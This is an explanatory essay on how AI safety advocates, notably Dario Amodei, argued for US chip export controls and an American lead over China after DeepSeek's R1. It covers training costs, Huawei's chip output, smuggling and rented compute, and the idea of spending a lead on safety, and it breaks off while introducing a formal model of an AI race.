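# How AI safety advocates argued for beating China after DeepSeek

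## What DeepSeek released and where safety advocates stood

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a model nearly as capable as the best American models at the time, and let anyone download it. The release alarmed investors and politicians in the United States. AI safety advocates also responded. These are the labs, researchers and campaigners whose stated concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse, such as making a biological weapon, or because people lose control of it. Several prominent advocates said the United States should tighten its limits on selling chips to China and ensure that democracies stayed ahead. Others objected strongly, because safety advocates had warned for years that a race to build advanced AI was itself the danger.

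### The two models

DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which it published in late December 2024. V3 is a large language model with 671 billion parameters (also called weights), the numbers that make up a trained model. Its design, known as a mixture of experts, uses only 37 billion of them on a given piece of text, which saves a great deal of computing. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) rated the model as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

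The famous figure of about $6 million comes from the same report. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips from the American company Nvidia, using 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. The researchers said that this sum leaves out their earlier research and experiments, so it covers one successful training run, not everything the company had spent. Many people nonetheless compared it with the billions that American companies were spending in total. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fairer comparison in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the end of January 2025, when he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. On those numbers, V3 was several times cheaper to train than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is impressive but far short of hundreds of times cheaper.

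DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for good results. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method. The model produced 16 answers to each question. A simple program checked the answers to mathematics and coding questions that had a definite solution, and training then shifted the model toward the answers that scored above their group's average. No one had to write worked solutions. In a first version, R1-Zero, accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition for high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the researchers added further rounds of training for R1, including some on helpfulness and on refusing harmful requests.

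DeepSeek later said this second stage cost only $294,000 on top of the cost of V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Amodei thought R1 was less interesting than V3 as engineering because it largely reproduced what OpenAI had done months earlier with its reasoning model o1. But R1 was an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek published its weights and anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter them. OpenAI had not published o1's weights.

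By Monday, January 27, a week later, DeepSeek's free assistant had passed ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17% that day, wiping out $593 billion, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*). Investors had reasoned that if good models needed fewer advanced chips, the firms selling those chips were worth less. Michael Froman (2025), president of the Council on Foreign Relations, reported in *DeepSeek* that many people were calling the episode a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Some of them also questioned US chip restrictions, because a Chinese company had come near the frontier even though the United States had been trying since 2022 to keep advanced chips out of China.

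### How the chip controls worked

Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a license for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, administers the controls on chips. It keeps a list of controlled goods, and exporting one may require a license, depending on the item, the country and the buyer. When people say that Washington "banned" a chip for China, they mean that a seller needs a license and the bureau will usually refuse it. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology. Without that provision they would have little force, because Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made in Taiwan.

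The relevant controls date from October 7, 2022. They covered advanced chips and the machines and parts that a Chinese manufacturer would need to make its own. The bureau had to keep revising the limits because Nvidia designed new chips to fit just under each one.

Nvidia's leading data-center chip at the time, the H100, fell under the controls from the start. Training a large model requires connecting thousands of chips, so performance depends on both how fast each chip calculates and how fast the chips pass data to one another. The 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it exceeded the limits on both speeds. Nvidia therefore made the H800 for Chinese customers, with the link between chips slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The H800 was legal to sell, and the slower link was not much of a handicap. The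 bureau came to think that such chips could train models nearly as well as the forbidden ones.

In October 2023 the bureau changed its test for restricted chips, which barred sales of the H800 to China. According to analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the new test ignored the speed of the links between chips. It instead measured a chip's total processing performance (roughly, how many operations it performs each second) and its performance density, or total performance divided by the chip's area. A data-center chip now needed a full license if its total performance score was at least 4,800, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92. The second condition stopped buyers from making up for weaker chips by purchasing more of them. Within weeks, Nvidia responded with the H20, which has fewer computing cores but fast memory,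 so it is less suited to training models but well suited to running them. The H20 was still legal to sell to China when R1 came out.

H800s could be legally exported to China between the two rules, and Amodei thought DeepSeek's had probably shipped before October 2023, while this was still the case. CSET's analysts had predicted in 2023 that Chinese companies would rely for a while on chips they had already imported and on less advanced ones.

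The bureau issued two more rounds of export controls just before R1. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and added 140 Chinese entities to its list of restricted buyers. On January 15, 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers to keep Chinese firms from using the chips through data centers elsewhere. The rule also covered, for the first time, the weights of the most advanced closed American models. R1 appeared five days later, so neither measure can have had much effect on it.

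### Racing as the danger

For most of the preceding decade, safety advocates had talked about competition in AI mainly as something to prevent. One of the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers drew up at a conference in California in 2017, is titled "Race Avoidance" and asks teams building AI to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety standards. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) explains the worry behind this principle, which is that every team has a reason to hurry because the first to a breakthrough can expect most of the money, prestige and market power.

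Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh applied the point to nations in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished an actual race to develop AI from talk of one and assessed the risks of both, including weaker safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. The distinction matters for the debate after DeepSeek. If talk of a race carries its own risks, an advocate who uses that language to win a hearing in Washington may add to the problem, even when proposing a sensible policy. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked researchers to look for ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation. Outside academia, *Killer Apps* (2019), a report from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, makes much the same complaint about the phrase "AI arms race".

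The best-known statement of the position is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organization, published in March 2023. Its signatories described the labs as caught in an "out-of-control race" and asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly, as GBH (2023) reported. They were therefore calling for a collective pause, not for one lab or country to stop while the rest continued.

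### The China argument before DeepSeek

It would be wrong to think that safety advocates discovered China in January 2025. Some people with a background in catastrophic risk had a hand in the chip controls from the beginning. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces key work on the 2022 rules to a small group who had overlapped at CSET and in the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded CSET, and it funded the RAND Corporation, another institute with influence on the Biden administration's thinking. (It is also the main funder of Transformer, whose article is nonetheless a critical one.)

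This evidence shows more about careers and money than about motives. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rules, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), justified them by citing China's military modernization, its weapons of mass destruction and its surveillance of its own citizens. It did not mention losing control of AI. People who feared an AI catastrophe and people who feared the Chinese military could support the same rules, and many in the first group probably had both fears.

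The argument came into the open in 2024. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness." He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, to arrive soon. He thought it would decide the balance of power between states, and that the survival of the free world would be at stake once the Chinese Communist Party realized this. He called for a trillion-dollar program of data centers and power supply so that the United States would build AGI first. Transformer notes that he then started a hedge fund that invests largely in energy, chips and data centers. The fund gives him a financial interest in his conclusion, though that does not make his reasoning wrong.

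Amodei set out a more diplomatic version in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He called it an "entente" strategy and credited the idea to a RAND draft. A group of democracies would scale up their AI quickly while denying their rivals the chips to do the same. The group would then share the economic benefits with countries that moved toward liberal democracy and use its superior AI-equipped military to pressure those that refused.

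The view of AI as a race that either the United States or China must win was also gaining ground outside the safety world. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. Amodei, too, had already taken the position he defends in his essay on DeepSeek. In early January 2025, about two weeks before R1, he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, published an op-ed in favor of stronger chip controls. They argued that China's best AI chips, Huawei's Ascend series, were well behind Nvidia's, and that China might not be able to make enough of them.

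### What was in dispute

The older safety position is based on the premise that a race to build the most powerful AI systems makes a catastrophe more likely no matter who wins, because the racers will build systems they do not yet know how to control. Whether an advocate who argues for beating China has abandoned that premise depends on which of several claims they are making.

The mildest is that relative position matters. It makes a difference, on this view, whether the United States or China has the more capable AI, since an authoritarian government might use it to dominate other countries or its own people. One can believe this and still think that everybody is going too fast. Support for chip controls need not commit anyone to more, because the controls hold one side back without requiring the other to speed up. (Whether they provoke China into trying harder is another matter, and a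 serious one.)

An advocate may also grant that slowing down unilaterally is harmful. If the most careful developers stop and the others do not, people who care less about safety will take the lead. The signatories of the 2023 letter seem to have allowed for this when they insisted on including all key actors. This risk is a reason to seek a verifiable agreement, and it becomes a reason to go faster only if no such agreement is possible.

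The claim that building fast is acceptable means that a developer may advance capabilities as quickly as it can, knowing that the means of control are immature, because a worse actor would otherwise get there first. Aschenbrenner's build-out depends on this claim, as does the part of the entente strategy in which the democracies scale up quickly. The claim directly contradicts the older premise and does not follow from the two milder claims. To accept it, an advocate must also believe that China would refuse to slow down together with the United States, or could not be trusted to, and that coming second would be worse than the added risk of losing control of a system built in a hurry.

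## Why chip controls were said to matter more after DeepSeek

The view that relative position matters supports chip controls only if the controls work. In late January 2025, many people thought DeepSeek's cheap training had shown that they did not. Amodei wrote his essay on DeepSeek to answer this objection. He wrote that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important" than they had been a week earlier.

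### Cheaper training and the demand for chips

Amodei starts from scaling laws, the finding that models get steadily better at a wide range of tasks as developers train them with more computing power. In his hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

Meanwhile, better designs, software and chips keep lowering the cost of a given result. An improvement that doubles efficiency lets a developer reach the 40% mark for $5 million instead of $10 million. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms alone raised efficiency by a factor of about 1.68 a year. By 2025 he guessed that the factor was about four, including gains from engineering and hardware.

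Amodei thought companies would respond to cheaper training by buying more chips, whereas the objection to the controls assumed they would buy fewer. In his view, a more capable model is worth so much that a company able to reproduce last year's $10 million model for $2.5 million would still spend $10 million or more to get a better one. He therefore expected spending on the most advanced models to keep rising even as the price of any given ability fell, and whoever had the most chips to still have the best models.

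He used the same figures to judge whether V3's low cost was surprising. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote. With costs falling fourfold a year, an equally good model should by then have cost about a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, so a model as good as V3 would need only half as much computing power. Together, these two factors meant that a model like V3 could cost an eighth as much as Sonnet and still be "on trend".

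By Dario Amodei's estimate, V3 would be on trend if it cost about one-eighth as much to train as Sonnet. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.576 million, so V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million. If Sonnet cost less, V3 was more expensive than the trend predicted. Amodei said only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", which is too vague to show which was true, and he concluded that DeepSeek was on trend at best.

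The fourfold rate is a guess, and the factor of two is one company's judgment of a competitor's product. Still, other people reached similar results without Anthropic's private figures. Just Security, a journal of national security law and policy, calculated that better algorithms alone halve training costs every eight months (about a 2.8-fold drop per year). It put the expected cost of a final training run for a GPT-4-level model by then at around $3 million, and by that estimate V3 was not especially cheap.

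R1 needed a separate explanation because reasoning models were new. Developers were spending so little on the reinforcement-learning stage that increasing spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains, and any company with a good base model could build a reasoning model. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly, once the leading companies were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on that stage.

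Because DeepSeek's model was on trend, the argument so far supports only the claim that chips mattered as much as before. The added urgency comes from what DeepSeek revealed about China. This was the first time a Chinese company had led the way in demonstrating the expected fall in costs, and Amodei attributed this to very talented engineers. If China had the talent and the money, chips were the main thing it lacked.

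### Thousands of chips or millions

According to press reports, DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. Amodei put their cost at around $1 billion and guessed that the major American AI companies had only two or three times as many. By these figures, DeepSeek was well equipped, so its success was not a case of a poor laboratory beating rich ones.

He expected the next stage to be far larger. He thought that building AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would certainly have the chips. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time, and the world would be "unipolar". If China could get them, the world would be "bipolar", and he feared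 that China would then pull ahead militarily.

He also used the difference in scale to answer people who pointed to smuggling. He argued that traders can hide $1 billion of business, but that $10 billion is hard to hide and $100 billion harder still, and that a million chips are difficult to move. He even took DeepSeek's mix of chips as a sign that the controls worked, because a company free to buy anything would have had only H100s. Of the chips DeepSeek had, only the H100s must have been smuggled, and he wanted the government to ban the H20 too.

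In the essay, Amodei forecasts machines smarter than almost everyone within about two years, but he does not discuss the danger of losing control of them. He treats who will own the chips as the question that matters. Nothing in the essay indicates that he ran a company founded on worries about AI safety.

### Other arguments for the same policy

Several analysts defended the controls that week without relying on Amodei's forecast. In a guest essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Heim and Huang argued mainly that it was too soon to judge them. They said the restrictions had only begun in earnest in October 2023, and Chinese companies were still using data centers full of chips from before then. They expected the real test to come when those companies had to replace or expand those data centers. American companies were already building sites with hundreds of thousands of chips, while China's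 existing sites had tens of thousands.

They also named two effects of cheaper training. The "access effect" lets smaller developers reach abilities that only the leaders had before. The "performance effect" lets the leaders use the same savings on their larger clusters to build stronger models. DeepSeek was an example of the access effect, and people who took it as proof that chips no longer mattered had overlooked the performance effect.

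Heim and Huang thought the controls would do more to limit what a country could do with its models after training than to stop any one training run. By their figures, AI companies use 60% to 80% of their computing to run models, which serves customers and also produces data for training the next model. They quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said Chinese developers needed about four times the computing to get the same result, twice as much because their training was less efficient and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. "Our problem has never been funding," he said, blaming the embargo on high-end chips instead.

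This version of the argument is awkward for anyone who mainly fears misuse. Heim and Huang noted that a shortage of chips would hinder mass surveillance, which requires running a model on an enormous scale, but would do little about uses that need only a single user. A terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon is one such user, so chip controls may slow a government without making this kind of catastrophe much less likely. The two analysts therefore also wanted governments to build up defenses, since they expected the capabilities to spread anyway.

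In *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, published by Lawfare, Ball (2025) compared computing power to energy, since having more of it almost never hurts. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, had never expected the controls to stop one Chinese company from reaching a particular test score. The method behind reasoning models was an algorithm, which no government can put under export control. A company can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a better one. Ball thought DeepSeek had probably done so, because V3's outputs often described it as a model made by OpenAI. But he argued that the controls could deny China the computing power to serve AI to a whole economy and army.

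The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) argues by analogy that if Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times as far on the same gasoline, large oil reserves would have become more valuable. It also says the controls should have more effect over time, because they set a fixed limit on performance, roughly at the level of the H100, while the chips Americans can buy keep improving. Each new generation of chips takes two or three years to develop and deliver, and puts more computing power above the limit.

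These allies supported safety advocates on restricting Chinese access to chips, but not on restricting American companies' conduct. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote that safety regimes based on licensing model releases were probably doomed, because cheap training would put such models in too many hands. Ball thought the benefits of open-weight models still outweighed their risks, and was more worried about the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures.

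### The case that scarcity helped China

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) draws the opposite lesson from the same release. It argues that limited computing forced Chinese engineers to economize, which led them to training methods that Americans, with nearly unlimited computing, had not found. The controls may therefore be speeding up Chinese AI, and the paper expects a greater challenge once China makes its own advanced chips, as it eventually will, because it will then have both the hardware and the efficient methods. Brookings recommended that the United States invest at home, regulate lightly and try to advance faster than China instead of slowing it down.

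Nvidia also argued that if Chinese companies cannot buy American chips, their money goes to Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, and helps it improve. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, but according to McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, fear that Huawei was becoming a real competitor was part of why the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to allow sales to China of the H200, a chip much stronger than the H20. In *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, Liao defends a warning by Nvidia's chief executive on technical grounds, arguing that Huawei's chips need not match Nvidia's individually if Huawei can connect enough weaker chips into one well-organized system.

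Defenders of the controls gave several partly conflicting replies on efficiency. Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, arguing that the company was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals. The Foundation for American Innovation agreed that necessity had pushed DeepSeek to find tricks, but said nobody would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up 90% of their computing power to become more inventive. Heim and Huang thought DeepSeek had needed a lot of chips to discover how to use fewer, since finding an efficient method takes many experiments. The controls had not yet achieved much if Amodei was right that DeepSeek was hardly constrained. But Liang said chips were his company's great problem, and if he was right, the controls were working, though they may also have prompted some of the innovation.

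I think another point in Amodei's essay answers Brookings best. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them within months, on many more chips. Rivals can copy an efficient method once it is no longer secret, but to match an advantage in hardware they have to be able to make or buy the hardware.

Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028* points out that Beijing had launched Made in China 2025 and a national chip investment fund years before the controls. This shows that China wanted its own chips in any case, but it does not rule out that the controls affected how hard China tried. The chips Huawei has managed to make are better evidence on that question.

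### Huawei's output in 2026

Amodei predicted in a footnote that China's own chips would not compete with American ones "any time soon". In late 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated the gap by multiplying the performance of each Huawei and Nvidia chip, taken from the companies' published plans, by the number of chips each company would probably make. His most generous assumptions had Huawei making 800,000 chips in 2025 (twice the highest public estimate), 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. On those assumptions, Huawei's output came to about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. On his median assumptions, it would be under 3% and fall to 1% by 2027. Anthropic cites the 4% and 2% figures without mentioning that they come from the assumptions most generous to Huawei.

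A later estimate suggests that the generous assumption was wise. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's newest chip delivered about one-seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so its total output of computing power would be roughly 4% of Nvidia's. The forecast was for 50% more chips than McGuire's median case allowed, but Huawei was still about four years behind Nvidia, and Somala and Bye expected that gap to last until 2030.

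The United States also has suppliers other than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's own AI chips reached the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Huawei made fewer than 2 million AI chips in all of 2026, and none of them matches an H100.

Huawei's weakness comes from the controls on chipmaking machines and memory. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it cannot pack transistors as tightly as Nvidia's manufacturer in Taiwan. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times the usable memory that China's entire supply would provide it in 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The ban on selling Nvidia's chips to China, which was Amodei's subject, does not hold Huawei back and may well help it by removing its strongest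 competitor.

There are signs that the controls have helped Chinese chipmakers. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June that the two Chinese firms were set to dominate the country's AI servers as Nvidia retreated. The same month, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) described a government plan for 80% of the chips in new data centers to be Chinese, though factories may not be able to make enough of them. Huawei has also brought forward its next training chip by nine months. Brookings and Nvidia were right that the controls would leave Chinese chipmakers with eager customers and a determined government, but so far they have been wrong to suppose that demand would be enough. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that in September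 2026 Huawei shelved its plan to sell AI chips around the world because it could not meet demand at home.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to estimate, for Epoch AI, how many chips Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia holds. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building, because the heat a building can shed limits the power its chips can draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

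Only two other Chinese sites examined in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's computing power. Yet Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would leave it far behind even if Colossus 2 stopped growing. Huawei can connect weak chips well, but it does not have enough of them to close the gap. Liao's point about systems does not change this, because the estimate already covers a whole site of linked servers.

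DeepSeek had trouble using Huawei's chips. After the United States let H20 sales resume in July 2025, SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reported that Huawei hardware had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model and that DeepSeek's models still ran mostly on Western chips. DeepSeek's researchers had found that Huawei's 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100. Software is part of the problem. Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

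### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. The range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers used two methods, one based on court cases and press reports about chips leaving legitimate sellers, and the other on the number of dealers in China and the volumes they handle. The results were roughly similar (medians of 530,000 and 700,000), but both methods depend on a guess about how much smuggling has gone unnoticed.

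In the largest prosecution, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, which Epoch AI counts as up to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth reaching China, in April and May 2025, and courts have yet to test most such allegations. An earlier case that ended in a plea deal involved only 1,776 chips. Customs records also suggest a large unprosecuted trade. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

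This makes Amodei's claim about smuggling look too confident. At the price per unit of computing in the Supermicro case, 660,000 H100-equivalents would cost around $12 billion, and he had thought even $10 billion would be hard to hide. In his defense, the smuggling was spread over two years and many dealers, and investigators did uncover the biggest schemes. But he was writing about whether smuggling could matter at the scale of a country, and it evidently can.

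The larger gap in Amodei's argument is that a company can train a model on chips without owning them or bringing them to China. American law controlled the sale of chips but not their use over the internet, so a Chinese company could legally rent chips in another country that it was forbidden to buy. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their leading models this way in data centers in Southeast Asia, as Anthropic notes. Amodei's essay does not mention renting, though Brookings had raised it as a weakness of the controls the same week, and the Foundation for American Innovation had asked Congress to close this gap in the law.

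The government took almost two more years to restrict the rentals. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security was mapping them, prompted by the Chinese model Kimi K3. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a license for any data center worldwide that serves Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that already have such customers must get a license or cut them off by February 17, 2027, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

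The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that in October 2026 China had access to a total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents of computing, about 1 million of them rented abroad (ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026)). Amodei had said that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. By this count China has them, but they are spread over many companies, and the American total has grown much faster than he needed for his argument.

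### The gap between the best models

Chip controls were meant to hold back Chinese models, and the forecast has been least accurate on this point. In January 2025 Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models 7 to 10 months older. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress put the best Chinese models about 6.5 months behind the best American ones, though it estimated that the United States had about 16 times as much computing for training. The two estimates used different methods, so they do not prove that the gap has narrowed, but they give no sign that it has widened. The period in which several companies could build good reasoning models "rapidly" has not ended either. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made the opposite forecast, that China would probably match American models during 2025 while remaining far behind in computing. This was too bold about the models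 but closer to the general pattern.

The result is odd by Amodei's own arithmetic. If the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of 4 each year, a country with one-sixteenth of the computing power should reach that ability two years late, because costs fall by a factor of 16 (4 × 4) in two years. A lag of 6.5 months corresponds to a computing disadvantage of only about a factor of 2. This comparison is crude, since no country puts all its training chips into one model, but something seems to be making up most of the difference.

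Anthropic says that Chinese companies keep up through skill, by evading the controls, and by distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It argues that the American lead could grow to 12 to 24 months if the government stopped the evasion and distillation. That is plausible and fits the arithmetic, but Anthropic sells the models in question. Its argument also makes the case for controls hard to refute, because a wide gap would count as evidence that they work and a narrow one as evidence that they need tightening. Brookings would explain the same narrow gap by Chinese efficiency, which export rules cannot remove.

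The new limits on renting should help to separate these explanations. By early November 2026, Nvidia had begun to restrict its cloud partners' business with Chinese customers, and the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). That price suggests that buyers cannot easily do without the chips. If, a year or two after the rentals stop, Chinese models are still only about six months behind, it will be hard to argue that access to American chips was what kept them close.

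## The argument that a lead over China buys time for safety

A six-month lead over Chinese models helps to prevent a catastrophe only if the United States does something useful with the time. Amodei didn't suggest a use for it in his essay on DeepSeek, but he did in February 2025, when Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked him how someone who had warned about racing had come to favor export controls. Amodei answered that the two positions "aren't really opposed", because a country that is well ahead can use part of its lead to make its own AI safe. This argument ties safety to winning more directly than the case for chip controls alone does.

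### Amodei's reasoning

Amodei first argued that if the United States and China are level at every stage, each has strong economic and military reasons to keep going, and neither can stop without handing the advantage to the other. Each also has to worry that the other's systems are unsafe and that the other will use them to dominate. Amodei called this a dilemma "where there are no options". He thought only very strong evidence of danger could change it, and that nobody had such evidence yet. He told advocates of a pause that producing it should be their "number one task".

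Opponents of AI bills in the United States had been saying that if Americans slowed themselves down, China would jump ahead. Amodei, the head of a safety-minded company, conceded that this argument was "absolutely correct". Taken at face value, it means that a country with no lead over its rival cannot adopt any safety rule that slows it down without falling behind.

Amodei wanted the United States to build a lead that it could use to work on safety. If it were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps spend six months of that time on safety and still be ahead. A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Speeding up partly defeats the purpose because it leaves less time to be careful. Amodei liked export controls because they widen the lead without reducing that time. But he did not think controls would be enough by themselves. He expected the United States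 to need "some amount of acceleration" too, and admitted that the whole plan "may be futile".

He doubted that an agreement with China could replace a lead. He said American companies have a government over them, while the United States and China live in "Hobbesian international anarchy". He had heard that American officials who tried to discuss AI safety with China met little interest. He guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer, which he thought was worth having.

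### How long the lead has to be

In this argument, the American lead is the number of months China would need to reach the current American level. When safety work delays American progress, the lead shrinks by the length of the delay, so the United States avoids falling behind only if the delay is no longer than the lead. Safety research done alongside other work does not count as delay. A developer that slows to half speed loses half a month of lead for each month that passes.

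Nobody knows the lead, L, exactly. If the estimate could be up to E months too high, the longest safe delay is L − E months. The table shows this delay for three estimated leads when E is three months.

| Estimated lead | Position after a six-month halt, if the estimate is right | Longest safe halt, if the estimate may be three months too high |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months ahead | 21 months |
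| 6 months | Level | 3 months |
| 3 months | 3 months behind | None |

Amodei's example works easily because he chose a two-year lead and a six-month delay. If the lead were only six months, the same delay would bring the two countries level, which is the situation he wanted to avoid. And if that six-month estimate were three months too high, the United States would end up three months behind.

He also told ChinaTalk that two years was about the largest gap he could imagine, so his example describes the best case. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14, so the American lead never reached the two years in his example.

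Estimates of the lead also have a large error. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American leaders had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six- to 12-month lead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that American models had reached K3's level about a month and a half before K3 on one popular index, which gives a lot of weight to short coding tasks and work as an agent. On Epoch AI's index, which accounts for each test's difficulty, the gap was about five months.

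American and British government testers found a wide gap in hacking ability between Kimi K3 and the best American models. K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Tests that developers cannot see in advance tend to show a longer lead. *How far behind are open models?* puts open-weight models eight to 10 months behind the best closed ones on private tests, but only four to six months behind on public ones. By late November 2026, Ahmed was reporting a possible gap of up to nine months (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026).

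With a lead of about six months and estimates that differ by several months, a cautious government could not be sure it had much time to spend. But most of these figures may understate the lead that matters. They measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now, while the inequality depends on how long China will take to reach today's American level. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by scaling01's trend lines a Chinese model would match it 11 months later, in March 2027. This forecast assumes that Chinese progress would continue at the same rate if American progress stopped. If Chinese companies depend heavily on distilling American models, a halt would slow them as well.

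Months of model capability may also be the wrong measure of the US lead over China. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is compute, with about nine times as much as China.

### A formal model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modeled the problem mathematically long before DeepSeek existed. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

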